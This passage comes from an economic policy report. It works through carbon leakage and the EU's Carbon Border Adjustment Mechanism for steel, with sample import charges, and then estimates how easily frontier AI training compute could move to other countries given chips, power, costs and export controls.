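Those low leakage rates may not hold if firms pay a high carbon price in full. Most research on the EU ETS covers its first two trading periods, which ended in 2012. Even in 2019, an allowance cost only about €25, and a firm with 90 per cent free allocation paid an average of about €2.50 per tonne emitted. Paying the August 2026 price in full would cost it 33 times as much. Economists can't just extend the earlier trend, because leakage might rise little until the carbon cost exceeds the cost of shipping and then rise quickly. Estimates of how firms cut emissions at their plants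 are easier to apply to a higher price, because even firms with free allocation could already save the full price of an allowance by cutting a tonne.

### How steelmaking differs from share trading

The table compares European steelmaking with Swedish share trading under the 2 per cent round-trip tax. The steel costs come from the example above.

| | Share trading | Steelmaking |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of moving | Almost nothing for a foreign investor, who only has to change broker | Billions of euros for a new plant, plus shipping; only shipping if customers switch to an existing foreign mill |
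| Size of the levy | More than twice all other trading costs, which were about 0.9 per cent | A third of the profit margin with free allocation; more than three times the margin without it |
| Speed of response | American institutions went from avoiding a third of the tax to almost nine-tenths in three years | Months for imports from mills with spare capacity; years for a new plant |
| Return after repeal | Easy for each investor, but slow for the market | Possible for mills still running; expensive for those that have closed |

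European steelmakers therefore had less reason to move than Swedish share traders, who could avoid a large levy at little cost. The steelmakers' levy was small, and avoiding it would have been expensive. If a steelmaker had to pay for all its emissions, its levy would be as large relative to its margin as the one many share traders faced. Its plants would still take years to move, but its customers could switch to other suppliers much sooner.

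Neither securities trading nor heavy industry returns quickly once it has left. Trading came back slowly after Sweden repealed its tax because London still had more buyers and sellers. A steelmaker that has closed its furnaces and lost its workforce would have to spend heavily to reopen. If it has built a plant abroad, it has as much reason to keep running that plant as it once had to stay in Europe.

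## Can a charge at the border stop the leak?

Free allocation keeps heavy industry in Europe by sparing it most of the carbon price. A border adjustment instead makes importers pay a similar price on foreign goods. The EU began charging importers under its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) in January 2026, and it plans to withdraw free allowances as the charge grows. The charge removes most of the gain from making steel abroad and selling it in Europe. It gives much less protection to European steel exports and to European manufacturers that use steel. It also can't stop emissions from rising elsewhere when lower European demand makes fuel cheaper and other countries burn more of it.

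### How the charge changes the decision to move

The European mill in the earlier example emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and, without free allocation, would pay about €165 for those emissions. A foreign rival that pays no carbon price and spends €60 a tonne on shipping could undercut it by about €105. If the EU charges the rival's steel for the same 2 tonnes, that steel costs €60 more than European steel.

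The owners of the European mill would also gain nothing by moving abroad to supply the same customers. They would pay the €165 at the border instead of at home, plus shipping. For goods a firm sells back into Europe, the levy it saves by leaving, which is T in the earlier test for moving, falls to zero. If the new plant emitted 2.5 tonnes per tonne of steel, its owners would pay €206 instead of €165.

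A carbon price on home production combined with a charge on imports resembles a destination-based levy, because it applies to all steel sold in Europe. A full destination-based levy would also refund the carbon cost of exports, which the EU does not do.

### What an importer owes on a shipment of steel

Suppose an Italian importer bought 1,000 tonnes of hot-rolled coil, a basic flat steel, from an Indian blast-furnace mill in the third quarter of 2026.

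The importer first needs a figure for the emissions from making the steel. For now the charge on steel covers only direct emissions, not those from generating the mill's electricity. If the mill measures its emissions and an accredited verifier confirms them, the importer can use the result, here 2 tonnes per tonne of steel. Otherwise the importer must use a default value that the European Commission sets for each product and country. EUROMETAL's *Provisional CBAM benchmarks show high costs on defaults* gives 4.27 tonnes for Indian coil. The Commission marks up most default values by 10 per cent in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027 and 30 per cent from 2028.

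The importer then makes a deduction for free allocation, because European mills still receive free allowances and charging imports for every tonne would put foreign mills at a disadvantage. The deduction depends on the same kind of benchmark that governments use for European plants. EUROMETAL's *EU Commission finalizes CBAM benchmarks, default values ahead of January 2026 launch* (2025) gives the benchmark for blast-furnace coil as 1.370 tonnes. In 2026 the importer deducts 97.5 per cent of that, according to the consultancy GreenSutra's guide, *CBAM Free Allocation Adjustment in 2026*.

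The importer can also deduct any carbon price that the mill has paid in India. It must then buy one certificate for each remaining tonne of emissions. The Commission sets the certificate price at the average price in EU ETS auctions (*Price of CBAM certificates*). The price was €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026. *SKDM’de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro* (Crane, 2026) reports a price of €82.32 for the third quarter.

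The bill for each tonne of steel is therefore

bill = P × (e − k × B) − C

where P is the certificate price, e the emissions per tonne of steel, k the share of the benchmark that the importer can still deduct, B the benchmark and C the carbon price paid abroad per tonne of steel. The full rules also scale B by a correction factor that applies to free allocation generally, taken here as 1.

With verified emissions and no Indian carbon price, the importer owes €82.32 × (2 − 0.975 × 1.370), or about €55, per tonne of steel, and about €54,700 for the whole shipment. A European mill with the same emissions and benchmark would pay about the same for its allowances.

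If the importer relies on the default value, e rises to 4.70 tonnes with the mark-up, and the bill at the same benchmark is €277 per tonne of steel, or €277,000 for the shipment. That is very large relative to the price of steel. OPIS's *Provisional CBAM Calculation Values Pass Committee Vote* describes a cargo of Indian coil that sold for about €430 a tonne in December 2025, on which the charge at default values would be €270 a tonne. Riddell and Bonnet (2026), in *Navigating the European Union’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism*, explain that the EU deliberately sets the defaults high, which gives foreign mills a strong reason to have their emissions verified.

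The bill grows as the EU withdraws free allocation. The table keeps the certificate price at €82.32 and includes a slower schedule that the Commission proposed in July 2026.

| Year | Benchmark deducted, current law | Bill per tonne, verified emissions | Bill per tonne, default value | Benchmark deducted, July 2026 proposal | Bill per tonne, verified emissions, under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
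| 2026 | 97.5% | €55 | €277 | 97.5% | €55 |
| 2027 | 95% | €58 | €315 | 95% | €58 |
| 2030 | 51.5% | €107 | €399 | 58.5% | €99 |
| 2033 | 14% | €149 | €441 | 27% | €134 |
| 2034 | None | €165 | €457 | 15% | €148 |
| 2038 | None | €165 | €457 | None | €165 |

Carbon prices may not stay at this level. Riddell and Bonnet cite forecasts of €150 to €200 per tonne by 2034. At a carbon price of €175, the verified bill in 2034 would be €350 per tonne of steel under current law.

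### The timetable and the changes made in 2026

From October 2023 to the end of 2025, importers only had to report the emissions in their goods. They have owed money on imports since 1 January 2026 but have not yet paid any. Silva (2026), in *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*, reports that certificates go on sale on 1 February 2027 and that importers must surrender those for 2026 by 30 September that year. From 2027, at the end of each quarter, importers must also hold certificates for at least half of the emissions in their imports so far that year, after the deduction for free allocation. Mondaq's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism CBAM first release of CBAM certificate price* gives the penalty for missing certificates as €100 per tonne of emissions.

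Companies that import no more than 50 tonnes of covered goods a year are exempt, except for electricity and hydrogen. At the 2026 rate, an importer of 50 tonnes of the Indian coil would otherwise owe about €2,700. The EU loses little by this because, according to the amended *Regulation (EU) 2023/956*, a small proportion of importers account for the vast majority of the emissions. The OECD calculates that, even before the exemption, the charge affected only about 3 per cent of the EU's imports from other countries.

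The July 2026 proposal would give industries back 15 per cent of the free allocation they lose because of CBAM, and would end their free allocation in 2038 instead of 2034. *Out of balance* (Graichen, Gores and colleagues, 2026) estimates that plants in these industries would receive 13 per cent more free allowances in total. A company that moved production out of the EU would have to repay the value of free allowances it had received, which would add to the one-off cost of moving.

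Critics say the delay weakens the incentive to invest in cleaner plants. Francesco Lombardi Stocchetti of the environmental group Bellona told Dwyer (2026), for Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, that the EU could lose its credibility with investors and trading partners as a result. A company that has already paid for a low-carbon furnace, expecting its rivals to lose their free allowances by 2034, would have reason to complain.

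On 1 December 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed on a separate set of changes that add more products, give the Commission new powers against evasion and revise how importers calculate the emissions from electricity. They also agreed on a procedure for temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances" (quoted in Reuters, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*, 2026).

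The prospect of an exemption can disrupt trade. In January, the EU's trade commissioner suggested that the Commission might suspend the charge on fertilisers if it raised food prices. Traders described a "near-total freeze" in the fertiliser market, according to S&P Global's *EU CBAM hits the ground running then trips over fertilizer exemption* (2026). Buyers had reason to wait if they thought the charge might soon be suspended.

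Neither set of changes is law yet. The governments and Parliament still have to formally adopt the December agreement and negotiate the July proposal.

### European exports

The border charge does not help a European mill when it sells steel in Egypt or Brazil. The mill still pays for its carbon emissions, while rivals there may pay nothing. Without free allocation, the mill in the example would have to recover an extra €165 on steel that its competitors sell for €650.

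Moving can still save money for a mill that exports a lot. Suppose it makes 4 million tonnes a year and sells half outside Europe, and shipping to those customers costs the same from either site. Moving would save €330 million a year in carbon costs on exports but add €120 million for shipping to European customers. The net saving of €210 million a year would repay a €5 billion plant in about 24 years, compared with 12 in the earlier example without a border charge. Losing export customers is therefore a more immediate danger than relocation.

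A refund on exports would close this gap, but it might break trade rules. The World Trade Organization (WTO) lets governments refund taxes on products, such as value added tax, when the goods leave the country, but it generally prohibits subsidies that depend on exporting. Lawyers disagree about whether a refund of allowance costs would be a permitted tax refund or a prohibited subsidy, because a mill buys allowances for its emissions and not for a particular tonne of steel.

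The Commission has proposed a Temporary Decarbonisation Fund instead. EY (2025) reports that the fund would receive a quarter of governments' revenue from CBAM certificates and support investment in cleaner production by industries at risk. That investment could reduce the carbon cost of exports in ten years' time, but it would do little for a mill that is losing orders now. The slower withdrawal of free allowances would help sooner, because mills also receive them for the steel they export.

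### Finished goods made from covered materials

CBAM makes steel more expensive in Europe but originally covered few products made from steel. A European maker of steel shelving pays more for its steel, whether it is made in the EU or imported. A competitor outside the EU can buy cheaper steel and send finished shelves to Europe without paying the charge. In the OECD's simulations, CBAM protects steelmakers and similar industries but makes their European customers less competitive.

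The December agreement would extend the charge to 417 more products from January 2028. For a product to be included, carbon must account for at least 5 per cent of its cost, imports must supply at least 10 per cent of the EU market, and making the product must cause at least 150,000 tonnes of emissions (EUbusiness, *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism*, 2026).

Suppose a tonne of shelving costs €1,500 and making its steel caused 2 tonnes of emissions. At the full carbon price, those emissions cost €165, or 11 per cent of the shelving's price, so the shelving meets the first condition. A €500 washing machine containing 40 kilograms of the same steel does not meet it, because the carbon cost is less than €7, or just over 1 per cent of the machine's price.

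The first condition applies the charge where it is most likely to affect relocation, since few washing-machine makers would move to save €7. The extension would raise the value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion a year. If the OECD's 3 per cent refers to the same imports as the €111 billion, the share would rise to about 7 per cent. Companies could still avoid the charge by doing more of the assembly abroad, but each extra step would require them to move more of their actual production.

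### Resource shuffling

A foreign supplier can reduce its border charge without reducing its emissions. Suppose an Indian company owns a blast-furnace mill that emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and an electric mill that melts scrap and emits 0.3 tonnes directly. Each makes 1 million tonnes of steel a year, and the company sells half of each mill's output in Europe. After the charge begins, it sells all the electric mill's steel in Europe and all the blast-furnace steel elsewhere. The emissions from making the steel it sells in Europe fall from 1.15 million tonnes to 0.3 million, but the two mills still emit 2.3 million tonnes in total.

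This practice, called resource shuffling, is legal, and the company has told the truth about every shipment. The EU's new powers to trace goods and punish abuse therefore do little to prevent it.

The company has only a modest incentive to do this now, because the EU's benchmark for scrap-based steel is much lower, at 0.072 tonnes. In late 2026 the charge was about €19 per tonne for the electric mill's steel and €55 for the other mill's, a difference of €36. Without free allocation, the difference would be €140, so shuffling is likely to become more common as the charge takes full effect.

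Scrap metal offers another way to avoid the charge. If the rules count no emissions for scrap, a foreign smelter can send aluminium made from scrap to Europe and use newly smelted metal at home. Market sources in Fastmarkets' *Leaked CBAM provisional benchmarks largely in line with market expectations* said this loophole would stay partly open unless the EU also counted emissions from post-consumer scrap, the metal from discarded products.

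The EU could prevent shuffling between mills in one country by charging all their steel at the national average for emissions. But a mill that cleaned up its production would then save almost nothing at the border. The present rules lower the charge for mills that cut their emissions, but also for companies that only change where they send their steel.

### Cheaper fuel abroad

The border charge can't reach emissions that leak through world fuel prices, because most of them come from activities that never involve Europe. An Indian power station that burns cheaper coal to supply Indian homes exports nothing the EU could charge for.

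Charging every import in full would not change the leakage rates of 10 to 31 per cent in the earlier fuel-market example. If the fuel market is the largest channel for leakage, as Böhringer and Rosendahl's simulations suggest, even a perfect border charge would leave most leakage in place.

The EU has proposed no border measure for this, and it's hard to see what one would look like. A binding limit on emissions in the countries that burn the extra fuel would work.

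### How much leakage does the charge prevent?

The forecasts that Chen and colleagues reviewed imply that a border adjustment or a subsidy tied to output prevents about a third of leakage, or 9 of 27 percentage points. This estimate combines results for both policies from many kinds of model, so it is only a guide to what CBAM might do.

The OECD simulated CBAM and found that without it, stricter EU emissions trading would probably cause significant leakage. With it, the EU buys less from countries with carbon-intensive industry and more from countries with cleaner industry, which reduces leakage. World emissions fall if the high-emission producers then cut their output, but if they find other customers, the result is closer to resource shuffling.

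*Carbon tariffs, emissions leakage, and production relocation* models whether a firm would move its plant out of a northern country with a carbon tax when it has a dirtier competitor in a southern country without one. A charge on imports combined with a refund on exports can keep the northern firm at home, but only if it emits more than half as much per unit as its competitor. If it emits less than half as much, the two measures make it more likely to leave.

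Moving would then reduce world emissions, because the cleaner firm expands and takes sales from the dirtier one. A European mill that emits 2 tonnes per tonne of steel, competing with one that emits 3, would be well above the model's 50 per cent threshold, while a scrap-based mill that emits 0.3 tonnes would be far below it. The model has only two firms, so the threshold is unlikely to hold exactly in practice, but the result suggests that a border charge is better at preventing harmful moves than at preventing all moves. CBAM has no export refund, so it is weaker than the combination that works best in the model.

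### What trade data show so far

Importers who expect a new charge have a reason to buy early. If they usually import 100 tonnes a month, they might import 150 in December, 50 in January and 100 again from February. Comparing December with January would show a two-thirds fall in imports, although the charge had changed only their timing. A lasting effect would be lower imports, or imports from different mills, after importers had used up their extra stock.

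S&P Global's analysts found no strong evidence in shipping data of a rush of imports before January 2026. Steel and fertiliser imports dropped in the first week of the year but appeared to recover in the second. Importers declared 1.66 million tonnes of covered goods in the first week, 98 per cent of it iron and steel.

In *Beyond the Green Facade* (2026), Jaiswal, Khaitan and colleagues argue that stockpiling began much earlier. They compared covered goods with other EU imports between 2018 and 2023. Within three quarters of the Commission's first proposal in July 2021, imports of covered goods from emerging economies had risen by 42 to 49 per cent relative to other goods. They found no significant rise in imports from advanced economies.

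This is weak evidence of stockpiling. The charge was more than four years away in 2021, and few companies would store steel for that long. The researchers measured imports in euros, and metal and fertiliser prices rose sharply in 2021 and 2022. If the price of steel rises by 45 per cent, so does the value of an unchanged shipment. Imports also stayed high until the end of 2023, whereas stockpiling should be followed by a fall. The difference between emerging and advanced economies is harder to explain by prices alone, but the study included only 11 advanced economies.

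CBAM's effect on steel imports in 2026 will also be difficult to measure, because the EU tightened its import quotas at the same time. In May, traders told S&P Global that the quotas were a more immediate constraint on Asian steel than the carbon charge. Either policy could therefore explain a fall in total imports. A shift in imports from high-emission to low-emission mills within the same country would be better evidence of CBAM's effect, although it could still be resource shuffling.

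### Objections from trading partners and importers

Russia began a WTO dispute over CBAM in May 2025, and India and China have also criticised it. One legal objection is that WTO members must not treat the same product differently based on its country of origin, yet CBAM can charge different amounts for two identical steel coils.

The EU replies that the difference depends on emissions and carbon prices already paid, not on nationality. WTO rules also let governments restrict trade to protect the environment if they don't discriminate arbitrarily. In 2001 the WTO's appeal judges accepted an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles, after the United States made the rules more flexible. The EU's case is strongest for verified emissions and weaker for default values, because two mills with the same unverified emissions can owe different amounts just for being in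 different countries.

Another objection is that the charge falls on countries that are poorer than the EU and have contributed less to climate change. Riddell and Bonnet estimate that the charge on flat-rolled steel from Vietnam, if calculated from default values, would be €87 to €150 per tonne in 2026, equivalent to a tariff of 12 to 22 per cent. Only 0.7 per cent of Vietnam's exports come under CBAM, but about a fifth of its steel exports go to the EU. Small producers may also find it hard to pay for emissions measurement, verification and cleaner equipment.

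Defenders of CBAM point out that exporters can cut their bills by verifying their emissions, and that their governments can keep the money by charging for carbon themselves. But exporters have to pay for verification before it saves them anything. The EU could answer this objection better by spending some of the revenue on helping poorer exporters, but the proposed fund would support European industry.

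European importers complain about the paperwork. Alexander Julius, president of the steel distributors' association Eurometal, told S&P Global (2026) that rules published at the last minute had led to "excessive cost surprises". The Commission had issued more than 1,600 pages of calculation factors in December 2025, weeks before the charge began. In response to such concerns, it pointed to the first week, when importers made 10,483 declarations and national authorities reported stable processing times. This shows that customs offices coped, but it doesn't measure companies' compliance costs. The 50-tonne exemption spares most small importers the paperwork.

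### Have other countries adopted carbon prices in response?

CBAM gives foreign governments a reason to charge for carbon, because they can then collect money that would otherwise go to the EU. Suppose India charged the blast-furnace mill €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The mill would pay India €20 per tonne of steel, and the importer's bill to the EU would fall from €55 to €35.

The incentive is weak if the mill sells little to Europe. If it makes 1 million tonnes a year and sells a fifth of that to Europe, the Indian charge would cost it €20 million and reduce its customers' border bills by only €4 million. A government could avoid this by charging only for steel bound for Europe, but then the carbon price would not affect most of the mill's production.

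Turkey is the most plausible case of a country responding to CBAM. It was the largest source of covered imports in the first week of 2026, and its parliament passed a climate law in 2025 that provides for an emissions trading system. Crane lists that system among the factors that will determine Turkish exporters' bills. China extended its national system to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. It had planned to include heavy industry before the EU proposed CBAM, so the charge may have affected the timing more than the decision.

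How much these systems reduce the charge depends on what companies actually pay under them. A Turkish mill that receives most of its allowances free has little to deduct from the charge in Europe. In May 2026 the Commission published draft rules on which foreign carbon prices count, and Riddell and Bonnet warned that the details could still change.

### Britain's own border charge

Britain plans to introduce a CBAM on 1 January 2027 for aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen, and iron and steel. Importers will pay it as a tax to HMRC instead of buying certificates. HMRC published illustrative rates on 16 October 2026, which imply a much lower cost than the EU's charge, according to *UK unveils indicative CBAM calculation values for 2027* (Silva, 2026). A foreign company could therefore save money by sending its high-emission steel to Britain and its cleaner steel to the EU.

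Britain and the EU have agreed in principle to link their emissions trading systems, which would bring their carbon prices together and allow them to exempt each other's goods from border charges. Dwyer reported in July 2026 that the two sides were still negotiating. Until they finish, EU importers of British steel can deduct the carbon price paid in Britain, but they have to document the emissions and pay any difference.

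## How easily can frontier AI training move to another country?

A company could move one large training run abroad within a few months if it could rent about 32,000 suitable chips there. Moving all of a leading AI laboratory's computing would take years, because other countries have not yet built enough data centres with enough power. The largest training runs are also hard to move, since few foreign sites could host them.

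### What moves in days and what takes years

A developer can send the text for a large training run across an ocean in about a day. At four bytes each, 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) would take up 120 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second carries in 27 hours. Video is much bulkier. Ten petabytes of it would take three months on the same connection, so the developer would rent a faster one or ship disks.

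Model files are smaller. A model with 1 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or about 16 terabytes with the extra values needed to resume training. Sending it takes between half an hour and four hours, depending on whether those extra values are included.

Few staff need to move, because engineers start and monitor training runs over a network, and the data centre's operator employs the technicians who replace faulty parts. OpenAI and Anthropic already work this way, since they rent most of their chips from cloud companies.

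Moving chips to another country takes weeks or months. Air freight is quick, but technicians then have to install, connect and test the machines. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that this work took about three months, and had cut it to weeks by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some chips are also hard to find abroad. Anthropic trains partly on chips designed by Google and Amazon, so it can move that work only to places where those companies have installed them, unless it adapts its software to other chips.

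New data centres usually take years to permit, build and power. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites a July filing by the data-centre company TeraWulf for a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, with TeraWulf to deliver the capacity across 2027 and 2028. Projects move faster in the United States than in most other countries, according to a Carnegie Endowment report.

The same report finds that grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are becoming tighter constraints in the United States, so the American lead may shrink. *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (Bragg, 2026) reports that voters in 13 states had decided 53 ballot measures on data centres by November 2026 and favoured limiting development in 52 of them. Such opposition could send data centres abroad even without a tax.

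Moving money takes days, but arranging a large loan takes months. Cape Fear Advisors describe a company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The company owes about $35 billion, of which the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Lenders on that scale would probably want a say before anyone shipped the chips to another country.

### Why training can be far from users

Light takes about 60 milliseconds to travel through 12,000 kilometres of optical fibre, roughly the distance from Virginia to Abu Dhabi, so a question and its answer spend at least 120 milliseconds in transit. This delay doesn't matter in training, because no user is waiting. The chips exchange huge amounts of data with one another but need little from outside the building once the training text has arrived.

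Someone reading a chatbot's answer would hardly notice a 120-millisecond delay. The delay matters more in a spoken conversation, or when an AI agent works step by step on a user's own computer. If the agent has to wait for 50 replies, the delays add up to six seconds.

Inference has other ties to particular places. Ina Fried, a journalist quoted by Bragg, points out that companies often need data centres in several countries for reliability and to comply with laws that require them to process data in a specific country or region. A bank might have to keep its customer records in Germany, for example, but could process them with a model trained anywhere.

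### A run of 10^26 operations

Analysts usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents, after a chip that Nvidia released in 2022. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. Suppose training makes useful work of 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A run of 10^26 operations then takes

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

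To finish in 90 days, the developer needs about 32,000 chips.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity at the end of 2025 and held about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so the run would draw about 36 megawatts (MW). A site with only H100s would need somewhat more, because much of OpenAI's hardware is newer and more efficient.

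The rental cost is less certain. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its stock of chips grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Using the midpoint as the year's average gives $1.74 per chip-hour, or about $120 million for the run. A high estimate comes from Anthropic's 2026 agreement to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Counting only the chips in Colossus 1 gives $5.71 per chip-hour, or about $400 million for the run. The true price must be lower, since the payment also covers part of Colossus 2.

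Even $400 million is a small sum for a leading laboratory. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026 (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). At that rate, the company spends the equivalent of the run's cost in one to four days.

Cheap electricity is a weak reason to move a training run, and it matters much less than whether a site has 36 MW to spare. The run considered here would use about 78,000 megawatt-hours. Pan, Alexakis and Konstantinou (2026) compared wholesale prices across the United States in *The Cheap Hours Don't Stay Cheap*. Their figures imply that power cost about $34 per megawatt-hour more in New York than in Texas in July 2025. Running in Texas instead of New York would have saved $2.7 million, or about 2 per cent of the lower rental estimate.

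Many frontier models need no more computing than this. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the company has clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes.

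Kaplan's statement doesn't rule out larger runs. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 may have taken 3 × 10^26 operations and that a larger successor might take 1.5 × 10^27. If he is right, the successor would need five times as much computation.

| Operations | Chips for 90 days | Power | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 36 MW | $120 million to $400 million |
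| 3 × 10^26 | 96,000 | 108 MW | $360 million to $1.2 billion |
| 1.5 × 10^27 | 480,000 | 540 MW | $1.8 billion to $5.9 billion |

### Which countries have the chips?

Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up there and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that the American share will fall only slightly by 2031.

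| Measure | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known clusters, May 2025 (Epoch AI) | About 75% | 15% | About 10% |
| AI compute by destination, 2022 to 2026 (Epoch AI) | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| Forecast for 2031 (Europe 2031) | About 69% | About 15% | About 16%, including 5% in Europe |

The cluster figures are the roughest. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, but considers the split between countries broadly right. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese data as a lower bound because little information about Chinese sites is public.

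Countries other than the United States and China have enough chips for a training run of 10^26 operations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If these countries have 18 per cent of that, they have about 3 million, and the run would need roughly 1 per cent of them. But most of those chips are already in use, and many are at sites too small for the run.

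The largest run in the table needs 480,000 chips, about 16 per cent of the 3 million. Even China, with the second-largest stock, has few sites of that size. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. If Colossus 2 has reached its planned 1.4 million H100-equivalents, Horinger has about 98,000, which is enough for either of the two smaller runs but not the largest.

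The Gulf states are the most ambitious newcomers. The Carnegie Endowment reports that they are offering energy and capital to attract developers. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 and several American partners, including OpenAI, announced a 1 GW data centre in Abu Dhabi and planned to open the first 200 MW in 2026. At 1.1 kilowatts per chip, 200 MW would power about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than five times as many as a training run of 10^26 operations needs. The war in Iran has made such plans riskier. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

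More large sites may follow. Europe 2031 forecasts 21 GW of AI data centres in Europe by 2031, and a few very large projects planned elsewhere outside the United States and China total almost 24 GW. Companies often cancel or delay such projects, so these totals are better read as the most that foreign countries might offer.

A developer that moves its training abroad and rents computing power there often rents it from an American company. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 48 per cent of them by value, and 56 per cent of those with reported AI uses. The data end in 2024 and include planned projects, and about a third of the total value has no identified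 operator.

### The rest of a laboratory's computing

The training run for a finished model accounts for only a small part of its developer's computing. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. If two-thirds went to research and development, that was about $5.9 billion, and a run of 10^26 operations would cost between 2 and 7 per cent of that amount.

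Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give a hypothetical example of a fuller breakdown, in which a laboratory uses 64 per cent of its compute to make models more capable and 21 per cent to serve customers, while 7 per cent sits idle. These figures are close to what Anthropic's filing suggests. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how they allocate their compute, which may make real figures easier to find.

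Much of the research share goes to experiments, in which researchers try a new method on a small model and adjust it based on the result. One experiment might need a few hundred chips for a week and could run in almost any country. Moving all the experiments would be much harder. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had at least 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If 60 per cent of these were for research, the company would need 600,000 chips abroad all year round, almost 20 times as many as for the single run and about a fifth of the estimated stock outside the United States and China.

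Reinforcement learning can be spread across distant sites. Much of the work is the model attempting problems, which a distant site can do if it regularly receives the latest version of the model. Sending a 2-terabyte model over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection takes less than three minutes, and the answers that come back are mostly text. The developer still needs enough chips at the distant site, but they don't all have to be in one building.

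### Renting, building or leaving

A developer that only wants to move its next training run can rent existing capacity. This could take weeks if a suitable site is free, or months if it has to wait for one. Large blocks of capacity sometimes change hands quickly. Anthropic pays SpaceX, which now owns xAI, $1.25 billion a month under a contract that lasts until May 2029, but either side can cancel it on 90 days' notice.

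The main difficulty is finding available chips. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30 per cent that year. Anthropic took on $5 billion of short-term computing commitments that cost notably more than similar capacity under multi-year contracts, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). If short-term capacity abroad cost 50 per cent more, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost an extra $60 million to $200 million.

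A company that already has data centres in several countries can avoid searching for a new site. Pan and colleagues simulated operators with sites across Texas that moved jobs to wherever electricity was cheapest. This cut the operators' electricity spending by 13.3 per cent without moving any buildings or grid connections. But the simulation moved many separate jobs. A frontier training run fills much of a site for months, so the company would need another site of similar size with enough free capacity.

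Building the next data centre abroad takes longer, probably two years or more for a large one, but it may not cost much more. 22V Research (2026) puts the rent for a powered shell, a building with electricity but no chips, at about $2 million per MW a year. That is about $2,200 a year for each H100-equivalent, compared with at least $15,000 to rent the chip. If a foreign building cost 25 per cent more, the total would rise by less than 4 per cent.

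Delay is a bigger problem. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year. If a company plans to expand its capacity at that rate but its foreign site opens a year late, it has a quarter of the capacity it planned for that year. Compute already takes 58 per cent of Anthropic's revenue (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*), so the company can't easily pay for spare sites as insurance.

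Fast growth also gives laboratories more chances to move than steelmakers or cement companies have. A cement company chooses a site perhaps once in several decades. If a laboratory's computing capacity quadruples every year, its current capacity will be only about 6 per cent of its total in two years. By then, it could do most of its computing abroad without moving any of its existing chips.

Laboratories have already committed to much of that growth. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres. A company with 20-year leases can't leave as cheaply as one that rents on 90 days' notice, so laboratories may become less mobile as they rely less on cloud companies.

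A laboratory that reincorporated in Singapore but kept all its chips in Tennessee would still owe any levy on computing in the United States. The legal work, shareholder approval and visas for senior staff would probably take a year or more, and the move might not change the company's tax status. Under American rules from 2004, a company that reincorporates abroad generally remains American for tax purposes if its old shareholders keep at least 80 per cent of it and it does little business in the new country.

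### Barriers other than tax

Export rules limit where a developer can use the best chips. The United States applies its rules to advanced chips made in Taiwan as well as at home, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them. In 2023 the United States extended its licensing requirement from China to a wider group of countries, including the Gulf states. In November 2025 it authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. Each company's full allowance is roughly 90,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 10^26 operations but less than a fifth of the number needed for the largest run in the table.

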